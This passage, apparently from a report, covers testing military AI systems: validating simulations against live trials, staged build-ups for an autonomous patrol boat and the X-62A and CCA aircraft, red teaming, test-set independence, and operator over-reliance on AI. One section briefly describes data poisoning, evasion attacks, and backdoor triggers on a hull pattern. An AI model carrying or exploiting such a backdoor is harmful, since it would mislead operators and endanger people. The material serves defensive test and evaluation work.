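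Hickok's results show how demanding this is. The simulated and live results disagreed in 67 of the 225 pairs across the five controllers, and in 57 of those the controller succeeded only in simulation. The variance of the paired differences, calculated separately for each controller and then averaged, is about 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the live results alone. Although the simulation ranked every controller correctly, using it would therefore have made estimates of the controllers' success rates less precise on average.

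Badithela and colleagues reduced chance disagreement between live and simulated scores by averaging many simulated runs, with slightly different starting positions, for each live trial. In one experiment with 60 pairs, the scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method cut the number of live trials needed by over 25 per cent. At a correlation of 0.59, it cut the number by over 20 per cent. These savings are useful when a day at sea is expensive, but testers still need most of the live trials.

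Testers can also give the simulation less weight when it agrees poorly with the real trials. They would have to estimate that weight from the same few pairs, and Badithela and colleagues found that one such method's error margins could become unreliable as they added simulated runs. As with the rules for counting stopped trials, the navy should choose its method before the trials begin.

### Combining simulations of different detail

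A detailed simulation with realistic camera images may be too slow to run thousands of times. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue for combining evidence from models and tests with different levels of realism throughout development. This is difficult because contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different aims and often cannot share data.

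The paired estimator extends naturally to this case. The navy could use a simple model in which vessels are moving dots, a detailed simulation with images, and live trials:

estimated live success = simple average + average of (detailed − simple) + average of (live − detailed).

Suppose the boat succeeds in 94 per cent of a million runs of the simple model. In 200 of the same encounters, its success rate is 4 percentage points lower in the detailed simulation than in the simple model. In 40 other encounters, its success rate is 10 points lower at sea than in the detailed simulation. The estimated success rate at sea is again 94 − 4 − 10 = 80 per cent.

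The simple model adds little precision here. If its result differs from the detailed model's in only 8 of the 200 encounters, it cuts the overall standard error from about 5.2 points to 4.9, assuming the better case above in which only 4 live pairs disagree. Most of the remaining error comes from the 40 live trials. Badithela and colleagues found the same limit in their experiment with a correlation of 0.59, where the main version of their method gained little after about 500 extra simulation runs.

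Testers can also fit a metamodel, a statistical model that predicts the simulation's results for conditions nobody has simulated. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends metamodels partly to help choose live trials. If the predicted success rate drops sharply as waves grow, the navy should use more of its sea time to test the effect of waves. But a metamodel is fitted only to the simulation's results, so it reproduces the simulation's errors and cannot show the effect of anything the simulation leaves out, such as spray.

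### Conditions too dangerous for live checks

The paired estimator works only if the live trials are a random sample of the simulated situations. Safety restrictions prevent this. Suppose the simulated boat succeeds in 96 per cent of encounters in calm daylight and 80 per cent at night in dense traffic, but the test range allows live trials only in calm daylight. Forty live trials might match their simulated pairs perfectly even if the real success rate at night were 50 per cent, because the pairs can correct only the daylight figure.

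Simulation errors that matter at night may have no effect by day. Leaving out spray makes no difference when the sea is flat, simplified radar echoes do little harm when there are no waves to hide a dinghy, and crude rules for other boats' behaviour hardly matter if those boats never come close. The guidebook distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which falls as testers collect more samples, from knowledge uncertainty, which falls only when they collect data in new conditions.

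A simulation can agree with live tests across a wide range of conditions but not within a narrower one. When Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm from four starting positions, one of them hard, live and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. Without the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulation no longer reduced the number of live trials needed. It had separated the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. Similarly, a patrol boat simulation could correctly predict that night encounters are harder than day encounters without helping testers predict which night encounters will fail.

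The Department of Defense manual on simulation tells testers to plan live trials so that they have to extrapolate as little as possible. Where they cannot collect enough live data on the whole system, they can divide the simulation into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. For night encounters in dense traffic, the navy might do this:

| Part of the simulation | Possible live check | What stays unchecked |
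|---|---|---|
| Boat's motion in rough water | Runs on an empty range | Motion while avoiding several vessels |
| Camera and radar signals at night | Recordings from a crewed boat | Signals during the patrol boat's own sharp turns |
| Behaviour of dinghies | Recorded tracks of real dinghies | Reactions to an uncrewed boat close by |
| Boat's response to sudden turns | Remotely controlled targets by day | The same response in the dark |

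The whole simulation could be wrong even if every part passes its test. A slightly late detection could delay the boat's turn, which would change the camera's view and make the next detection later still. Tests on recordings cannot reveal this chain of errors because the camera's path is fixed in a recording.

The manual also allows testers to extrapolate using physical laws. Engineers can use these laws to calculate the hull's stopping distance at speeds they have not tried, but no comparable law relates darkness to the classifier's error rate.

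For the classifier, testers can at least vary the conditions they are unsure about. They might simulate spray covering anywhere from none to half of the lens. If the boat performs well across that range, an error in the spray model matters less. If it starts to fail when spray covers a tenth of the lens, the navy must measure real spray before relying on the simulated results. Testers can apply this check only to features they thought to include.

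According to the manual, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions. Testers can still use the simulation to look for faults under those conditions. If the simulated boat rams a dinghy at night, engineers can examine the predictor's output and recreate the approach by day with a remotely controlled target. But the navy should not count a thousand simulated nights without a collision as successful live trials.

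## Moving in stages from simulation to free live trials

Testers use a build-up approach to move from a simulator to an unrestricted trial without hurting anyone. They start where a failure would be harmless, then add one real condition or lift one safety restriction at a time. Before each stage, they write down which results would allow them to move on and which would require them to return to an earlier stage.

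### Why testers lift one restriction at a time

Suppose a fault makes the patrol boat turn the wrong way in one crossing out of ten. Twenty crossings in front of a remotely controlled dinghy have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and the worst result is a wrecked dinghy. If the team starts with crewed dinghies, the fault is just as likely to appear, but people will be in the boat's path when it does.

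Small steps also make failures easier to explain, because engineers can start with the one condition that changed. If the team introduces darkness and unpredictable targets on the same day, and the boat then loses track of half its suspects, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

Testers can lift restrictions one at a time and still use covering arrays, which change many factors at once, by designing an array for the conditions each stage allows. Working in stages does delay the discovery of some faults. Four restrictions give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of lifted and kept, and a team that lifts one at a time tests only five of them. A fault that needs both darkness and a sudden turn can't appear until both restrictions are lifted, however many clean runs came before. The team should therefore keep protections such as the limiter and the safety operator in place for the first runs of every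 stage, even if every run in the previous stage was clean.

Like the rules for counting stopped trials, the criteria have to be in writing beforehand. Otherwise, a team with the range booked for the next morning can easily persuade itself that a near miss was a fluke. Besides safety and performance, good criteria also cover how closely the simulation predicted the results. If the boat did well but the simulation had predicted something quite different, the team has little reason to trust the simulation's forecast for the next, more dangerous stage.

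### What to make real, and when

Each stage involves choices about the vehicle, the people, the opponent and, for an armed system, the weapon. For the patrol boat, or an armed version of it, the safer options would be these:

| Choice | Safer option | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Crewed workboat carrying the patrol boat's sensors and software | The patrol boat's own speed, motion and stopping distance |
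| People | Remotely controlled targets | How real crews react to an uncrewed boat |
| Opponent | Target on a set course | Tricks that nobody scripted |
| Weapon | Simulated shot | The launch, misfires and the effect on the target |

A surrogate is a vehicle that stands in for the real one. In August 2025 the US Navy and the software company Shield AI used the company's Hivemind software to fly a BQM-177A, a drone normally used as a practice target, and checked its basic behaviour. Shield AI (2026) reports that Hivemind flew two of these drones together at a sea range in California that December. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, describes a mission beyond the remote-control operator's sight as a first for the project. The Air Force has used the larger MQ-20 drone as a surrogate in a similar way. According to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s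 Lattice AIs* (2026), an MQ-20 scored a simulated air-to-air kill, and an F-22 pilot later took control of one in flight.

A surrogate can also carry a safety pilot. The X-62A, the modified F-16 that tested Guardrails, carries one while standing in for future uncrewed fighters.

### The X-62A air combat programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the X-62A for its Air Combat Evolution programme. In the programme, learned controllers called agents flew dogfights (air combat within sight of the opponent). Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, described dogfighting as a problem to solve on the way to the goal of testing AI in the air.

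The agents started in simulation, where DARPA's program comfortably beat a human pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Agents from Shield AI, one of the contractors, trained by reinforcement learning, fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of steadily stronger opponents. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the next steps as ground trials with real aircraft hardware, followed by supervised flights.

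The company also reports that, before moving to live flight, an agent had to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it began as the attacker and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it began as the defender. The team also scored how smoothly it flew and how accurately it aimed. In flight, the crews had to break off if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. These thresholds are clear, but how much a 90 per cent win rate shows depends on how good the simulated opponents were.

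Between 1 and 16 December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights. Agents from DARPA's programme fought at close range against simulated aircraft controlled by other AI agents. Agents from a separate Air Force programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. The jet and the forces on it were real, but it could not collide with its simulated opponents. The flights could therefore test whether an agent trained in simulation could handle a real aircraft, with little risk beyond that of flying itself.

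In 2023 the team replaced the simulated opponent with a crewed F-16, though some press reports date these dogfights to 2024, when the Air Force announced them. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres before it attacked, in nose-to-nose encounters that brought the jets within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 0.6 seconds from Shield AI's 1,000-foot limit.

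In the X-62A dogfights, the AI agent flew against a real aircraft but did not have to find it. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the two jets exchanged data throughout the fight, which an enemy would not do. The dogfights are good evidence that an agent can manoeuvre safely near a cooperative aircraft, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could fight one that was hiding.

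According to Kohler, the team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. This process, which Shield AI calls "fly-fix-fly", improves an agent quickly. But the flights tested different versions of the system, so their results cannot be pooled into a success rate for the final version.

Some of the changes came from the pilots, who found on early flights that the agent was too aggressive when it closed in to fire its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and Shield AI reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety but gives no figures. The win-rate criterion could not have revealed this problem, because a win counts the same however aggressively the agent closes in.

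### Did the pilots switch the AI off?

Public accounts of how often the pilots intervened seem to conflict. Josh Wallin, who wrote CNAS's *Safe and Effective*, said at its launch that when DARPA moved its program from the simulator to a real aircraft, many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers led the test pilots to shut off the AI and end the test "right from the beginning". Kohler reported for the Air Force that no pilot had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

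Wallin's and Kohler's accounts can both be true if they concern different phases, and they probably do. Wallin was describing the move into the aircraft, and the first flights, in December 2022, were against simulated opponents. Kohler's claim covers only the later dogfights with the F-16. Shield AI's story of complaints on early flights, followed by retraining, fits between the two. But Wallin gave no date and neither account includes the number of interventions on each flight, so this sequence is an inference.

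The Air Force's claim that the switch went unused also doesn't show how often an agent was disconnected or a fight called off by other means. The X-62A's automatic safety trips can disconnect an agent without anyone touching the switch, and a crew can call off a fight by radio.

If Wallin is right, the agents that reached the dogfights were also the ones whose behaviour pilots would tolerate. That is welcome when two crewed jets fly close together, but some of the manoeuvres the pilots cut short may have been good tactics that no human would have tried. The team could have repeated those manoeuvres at high altitude against a simulated opponent, with the pilot agreeing to step in only at a stated limit.

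### The X-62A flights of 2026

Have Remy, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, is one of two more recent projects that extended the build-up from simulation to live flight. Students at the Test Pilot School flew the company's agents through more than 100 test points in which the jet had to evade a missile. According to The Aviationist, the agents went through billions of simulated missions, then an F-16 simulator, then live flight, with software updates within hours. The jet made real hard turns, but the missile was presumably simulated, since there were people aboard.

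Lockheed Martin described the result as "robust sim-to-real transfer" but published no success rate. The students tried out a tool that monitors whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation, which may be more useful to other testers than the result itself. A team could make consistent behavior a criterion for moving to the next stage.

The second project, Have Heat, dealt with the main gap in the 2023 dogfights. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor pod under the X-62A to intercept a T-38, a crewed training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) contrasts this with earlier tests that relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, a test wing spokesman says that humans locked on to the targets in the earlier dogfights,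 while this time the AI did so itself.

The aircraft, the sensor and the target were now all real. The jet completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company supplied both the agent and the pod, and it did not give the number of attempts, so the agent's success rate is unknown. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force specified how freely the T-38 manoeuvred or whether clouds or other aircraft were in view. An intercept meant reaching a good position, without taking a shot. The flights therefore show that an agent can act on real infrared data, which is a substantial advance on 2023, but not how reliably it would do so against a pilot trying to escape.

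Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a parallel project, the Air Force tested rules that keep an agent within limits set by its operators. The test wing expects to install a radar next and make some limited flights by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests early in 2027.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which the X-62A stands in for, are now flying too. The first two types are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which returned to flight in May after a crash in April.

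Their tests went from one aircraft to several. In February a single YFQ-44A flew under Hivemind's control and switched to Anduril's own software in the air. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*, named flights with several aircraft as the next phase. By November, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that Hivemind had flown the drones in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Formation flying adds a real risk that the drones will collide with each other, which a single-aircraft test cannot create. The tactics are harder to judge, because completing a manoeuvre shows that the software can coordinate several aircraft but not that the manoeuvre would work against an opponent trying to defeat it.

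The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes how the YFQ-44A's weapon tests also moved in stages. The drone first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check how it handled. The team then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment. In July 2026, the drone fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", one that existed only as data.

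Reports differ on whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) calls it a live munition, while an Air Force spokesperson quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) called it inert. Both could be right if it had a working motor but no explosive warhead. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". Its radar had no aircraft to detect, so he presumably meant that it followed target data sent to it.

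The test used a real launch and a real chain of command, from the human operator who ordered the attack to the drone that carried it out. Because the target was digital, the drone did not have to find a real enemy and the missile did not have to hit one. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in November the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at another digital target. The new challenge was mostly mechanical, since the missile had to drop cleanly out of a bay inside the aircraft.

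Other countries have moved on to physical targets. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, notes that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 hit one. Those shots tested whether the missile could find a real object in the air. They do not show that the Turkish or Australian drones have better autonomy, because a target drone on a known range is very different from a fighter that shoots back.

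The next stage is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in which the American drones will join crewed fighters in a mock attack on enemy air power. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two drones of each type had only just arrived on 3 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said in September that their part would be small, but he expected it to be their first live demonstration of the whole chain. He wanted to learn whether pilots come to trust the drones, as well as whether the radios and buttons work. One exercise with two drones of each type can expose problems with trust or equipment, but it can't establish how a fleet of 500, the Air Force's goal for 2032, would perform.

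The Air Force approved production of both types in June, before either had fired a missile or joined a large exercise. The rules allow this, because only full-rate production has to wait for the initial operational test. But it weakens the build-up, because a criterion for returning to an earlier stage of testing is easier to enforce while an aircraft is still a design than when a factory is making it.

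### A staged plan for the patrol boat

A build-up for the patrol boat might have eight stages. All the numbers are invented. The sailors who will use the boat watch its screens from stage 3, so that they aren't new to it in the operational test.

| Stage | What is new | Go on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated encounters, day and night | | Boat keeps its target in 90% of 2,000 encounters and never comes within 50 m of a vessel | Any approach within 50 m |
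| 2. Crewed workboat carries the sensors and software; a helmsman steers | Real sensors | Software detects 95% of nearby vessels by day and 85% at night | Detection is over 5 points below the simulation's |
| 3. Patrol boat on an empty range by day; remotely controlled target on a set course | Boat steers itself | No safety stops in 20 encounters | Two or more stops |
| 4. The same at night | Darkness | No safety stops in 20 encounters | Two or more stops |
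| 5. Target's driver, ashore, chooses its moves | Free opponent | Boat keeps its target in 24 of 30 encounters | Any approach within 50 m |
| 6. Crewed targets, first by day on set courses | People in the boat's path | No safety stops in 30 encounters | Any stop caused by the boat |
| 7. Sailors run four boats at once | Workload; boats meeting each other | No near misses in 10 patrols | Any near miss |
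| 8. Ordinary harbour traffic, free opponents | The full task | Operational test begins | Any near miss |

A person steers in Stage 2, so the team can introduce darkness and dense traffic early. This lets the navy learn how the classifier performs on small boats at night before the patrol boat leaves harbour. Stage 6 puts people in the boat's path, so the team returns to daylight and set courses, then works back up to free opponents at night.

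If a result falls between the last two columns, such as a single safety stop in stage 3, the team repeats the stage. The plan should cap the number of repeats. A boat that needs a stop in one encounter out of ten has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 encounters without one. With five attempts, that chance rises to 48 per cent. Even on a single attempt, a boat that needs a stop in one encounter out of fifty will pass two times in three. The stages catch gross faults before they can hurt anyone, but passing them does not establish that the boat is reliable.

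When a failure sends the test back, the team should return to the earliest stage that can reproduce it. If the boat swerves towards a crewed dinghy at night in stage 6, engineers can first replay the encounter in simulation. If the simulated boat doesn't swerve, the simulation has a fault, and they can recreate the encounter with a remotely controlled target instead. After the repair, the boat repeats a fixed set of encounters from each stage it has already passed, because the repair may have caused new errors.

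Stage 8 also requires the range to lift its ban on dense traffic in anything but calm seas and daylight. The navy can show the range commander the records from stages 2 to 7 as evidence. If the commander refuses, the navy can run stage 8 only in calm seas and daylight, and the ban stays in the register as an open entry.

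## Realistic opponents and ordinary operators

The result of the patrol boat's operational test depends heavily on the crews who play smugglers and the sailors who operate the boat from shore. If the crews follow a script, or the sailors are unusually skilled, the boat will look better than it is, even if the sea and light conditions are realistic.

### Opponents who adapt

Smugglers who lose a cargo to the patrol boat will change tactics. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boat tracks 95 per cent of suspects who run straight for the coast, 70 per cent of those who hide among fishing boats, and 45 per cent of those who approach out of a low sun. A scripted test that uses each tactic equally often gives a success rate of 70 per cent. In real use, the rate would fall towards 45 per cent as smugglers switched to approaching out of the sun.

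Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the Pentagon's first AI chief, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, as warning that "the adversary always gets a vote". Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for evaluating them in realistic conditions that include an adversary's likely actions.

The navy therefore needs an opposing force, a team that plays the enemy and is free to change its methods. After each night, the team's crews should learn which attempts worked and have time to plan the next ones. They should also know roughly what real smugglers could find out about the boat. If they have read its source code, they may beat it in ways no smuggler could. Crews that have never seen the boat will miss tricks that a local fisherman could describe after a month of watching it.

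Opponents learn as the trials go on, so later encounters are harder. If the boat succeeds in 9 of 10 encounters in the first week, 7 in the second and 4 in the third, the pooled rate of 67 per cent does not show the decline, so testers should report each week separately. The third week is probably the best guide to long service, although the sailors will also adapt and may reverse some of the decline.

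### Camouflage, false signals and attacks on the model

An opponent can interfere with what the boat senses without tampering with its software. Camouflage makes a suspect look harmless, and a decoy draws the boat away from the real one. Jamming masks a radio signal with noise. Spoofing, which means sending false navigation signals, is often worse because the boat can usually detect the loss of its satellite position but may accept a false one and keep operating in the wrong place.

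Other attacks target the learned component. The Department of Defense's AI test manual, 5000.101, requires survivability testing to include data poisoning, in which an opponent tampers with a model's data, and evasion, in which an opponent uses deceptive inputs to make the finished model err. It also lists interrogation and extraction, through which an opponent can learn about a model by querying it or extracting information from it.

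A poisoned model may behave normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a particular pattern on a hull. According to *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, testers can't feasibly try every possible trigger. They can instead make the model fail on purpose, as if it had met a trigger, and check whether the system's monitor detects the failure.

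The committee also found that making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, and that defences built against known attacks do not work against novel ones. Passing a fixed list of attacks therefore shows only that a boat resists those attacks. But testers shouldn't spend all their effort on exotic methods, because many published attacks assume free access to the model, which ordinary security makes unlikely. The committee thought conventional attacks on software and networks might be the larger risk.

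These are jobs for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Callahan (2025) suggests in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* that the results could also give operators a guide to the system's specific weaknesses. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing, but the suggestion is sensible. If the patrol boat's test sailors receive such a guide, the sailors who later use the boat need the same one, or the test will overstate how many errors those later sailors catch.

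### Substitutes for outdoor jamming and secret tactics

Jamming satellite navigation on a test range can also disrupt airliners, merchant ships and rescue services outside it, because the signals are so weak at the Earth's surface that even a modest transmitter can interfere with them over a wide area. Civil authorities therefore limit when, where and how powerfully the military may jam on its ranges. Testers also avoid using secret tactics in the open, because foreign ships, aircraft or satellites may record a new jamming signal, which would let an opponent start work on a defence.

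Testers have three main substitutes, each of which gives up part of the real situation:

| Substitute | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded chamber | The boat sits in a metal-lined room whose walls absorb echoes, and transmitters play the enemy's signals to its real antennas | Waves, movement, long distances and reflections from sea and land |
| Signal injection | A cable feeds jamming or false positions straight into the receiver | The antenna's own response, including any ability to block signals from one direction |
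| Simulated opponent | Software generates the enemy's moves and signals | Tactics that the programmers did not think of |

The navy could combine a chamber test with signal injection. The chamber test would show how the antennas and receiver respond to a jammer. The team could then inject a matching signal while the boat runs on an empty range, and see whether the boat holds its course and how the sailors interpret their screens. Neither trial covers the whole chain from the enemy's transmitter to the sailors' decision, so the register of safety restrictions should list outdoor jamming as a condition missing from the tests.

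Injecting false positions at sea is hazardous because the boat really will go to the wrong place. If the limiter that keeps the boat away from other vessels relies on the boat's satellite position, it will also use the false position and may fail to keep them apart. The range therefore needs a separate way to track the boat, such as a radar ashore.

### Four kinds of dataset

Testers can also try the patrol boat's classifier on thousands of stored images, but the result means little if the developer has already used those images to build it. The manual therefore distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

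| Dataset | Use | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how learning is going and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance | No |

"Validation" here has nothing to do with checking a simulation against the real world.

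The manual uses these names somewhat inconsistently. In one place it says that developers and testers share the test dataset, but in another it tells test organisations to withhold "the test datasets". The second passage presumably means the independent set.

Developers who can see a test set can spoil it without cheating. An engineer who notices that a classifier keeps missing grey dinghies in the test images will naturally add more images of grey dinghies to the training data. The classifier's score on the test images then rises faster than its ability to recognise dinghies it wasn't trained or tested on.

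The ordinary test set may also come from the same source as the training data. If the developer filmed one harbour in summer and split the pictures into its three sets, all three show the same harbour in the same season. The independent set has to represent operations, so it must include conditions that are missing from training, as well as spurious or faulty inputs. For the patrol boat, it might include pictures of winter fog, pictures of a foreign type of fishing boat and pictures from a camera half covered in salt. Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately, as with day and night.

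Testers have to see the developer's data to know what is missing. The manual gives them access to it but keeps the test data hidden from the developer. It also calls for the programme manager and the test organisations to jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and look after the test datasets.

Keeping shared examples out of the independent set does not guarantee its independence, because two neighbouring frames of a video are different images but show the same boat on the same wave. The navy should separate the sets by vessel and by voyage. It also has to protect them from outsiders. The National Academies committee warned that adversaries can use training or test data to work out how to make the system fail, even if they can only see the data.

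### How reuse wears out a test set

An independent test set loses value each time its results influence the developer's choices, even if the developer never sees an image. Suppose, with invented figures, that the set has 400 images and the developer submits 20 versions of the classifier, each of which would recognise 80 per cent of vessels in the long run. By chance, the scores will differ, with a standard error of

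√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 percentage points.

If the chance errors are independent, the best of 20 scores will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. The developer keeps that version, and the navy sees a score of nearly 84 per cent for a classifier that is no better than the other 19.

Real versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same images, so the inflation from choosing among scores would usually be smaller. It could be far larger if the testers give the developer details. A developer who knows which kinds of vessel each version missed can work on those weaknesses and ignore any that the 400 images don't happen to show.

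Testers can slow this wear by logging every use of the set, returning only a pass or a fail, and holding back one portion for a single final test. The manual also lists adding to the independent set over time as an option. New images should come from new voyages, because fifty more from the old voyages would add very little. The opposing force's tactics also become less useful as a test once the developer has tuned the boat against them.

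### Ordinary users

In their slides *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025), Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber argue that testing has concentrated on the machine and neglected how it works with its operators, which can affect performance. The patrol boat's classifier might be right nine times out of ten, but whether the navy stops the right vessels depends on what the two sailors do with its answers.

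Engineers and test pilots may not show how ordinary sailors and aircrew would handle a system, even though they are available and write good reports. Engineers know which outputs to distrust, and test pilots are practised at spotting odd behaviour and can fly the aircraft with attention to spare. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) notes that the usual pilot rating scales reflect the pilot's own skill, alertness and judgement, and that nobody has yet developed a scale specifically for aircraft with AI. A test pilot might therefore rate a display as easy to manage when it would overwhelm a new pilot at the end of a long shift.

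Expert testers should still fly the early, dangerous tests. After describing how test pilots switched off DARPA's dogfighting program, Josh Wallin advised bringing in operators during development instead of waiting for the operational test. For the patrol boat, the navy should draw sailors from the units that will receive it rather than ask for volunteers, which would attract enthusiasts. It should give the sailors only the planned training and have them work full watches with four boats each.

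### Measuring workload and reliance

Testers can ask operators to rate their own workload. The Bedford scale, which test pilots use, has ten steps based on how much attention a person has left for other tasks. Testers can also measure spare attention directly, for example by timing how quickly a sailor answers routine radio calls while following a suspect. The AI manual calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, but it defines "workload" as the amount of work the system can handle, so a test plan that copies this definition would leave out the sailors' workload.

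Operators can rely on a system too much, following it when it is wrong (automation bias), or too little, rejecting it when it is right (algorithm aversion). In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense asks for tests of "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability.

Both kinds of error have to be counted. Suppose the boat judges 200 vessels as suspect or harmless, and is right about 180 of them (all figures invented):

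| | Sailors accept | Sailors overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Boat is right | 162 | 18 |
| Boat is wrong | 8 | 12 |

The sailors caught 12 of the boat's 20 errors but also overruled it 18 times when it was right. Together they reached the right answer for 162 + 12 = 174 vessels, or 87 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the boat alone. If the sailors had wrongly overruled it only 5 times, the combined figure would have been 93.5 per cent. A test that counted only the errors they caught would have given the same result, 12 out of 20, in both cases.

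The table also omits cases where the classifier gives no answer. If it never marks a dinghy, the sailors have nothing to accept or overrule, and their failure to notice is an error of omission. Testers need to record these cases and how long the sailors take to notice. If the boat is moving at 15 metres a second and a sailor takes 20 seconds to realise that it is following the wrong vessel, it will have travelled 300 metres.

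Questionnaires are a useful supplement. Short, Cady and colleagues, in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock battles and simulations. But people's reports of their trust may not match their behaviour. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* favours observing people's choices in realistic simulations over relying on surveys alone.

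### Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked civilians, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, to play drone operators. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each marked as enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. They then had to remember how one of the images had been marked. A robot gave a second opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

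The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. However, the task was not meant to resemble real targeting, and participants did not learn during the experiment whether their answers were correct, so they could not discover that the robot's opinions were useless.

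In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets filmed scenes and asked them to shoot or hold fire (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Mock AI labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent. The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers then blurred and darkened the video for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 people in the second round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The cadets also remained confident when they were wrong, which is a good reason not to measure reliance by asking people how well they did.

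In a study by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, Israeli personnel leaned towards under-reliance on AI. They were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The difference was greatest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the research consisted of two experiments with 2,015 military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. However, the study measured willingness to strike, and caution about an AI system is a mistake only if its advice is at least as good as the officers'.

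These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants differed in how well they could judge for themselves. The Australian cadets could usually see whether a man held a rifle. Holbrook's participants had only a glimpse to rely on, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer (about 50 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who didn't defer). The tasks, people and stakes also differed, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, the patrol boat's sailors are most likely to over-rely on the classifier at night and in haze, when they can't check its answer against the picture. A test that safety rules confine to clear daylight would then miss the classifier's worst errors and the conditions in which the sailors are least likely to catch them.

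### How training and briefing change reliance

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

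In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and views on it. Testers who had used one group to predict the other's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about two.

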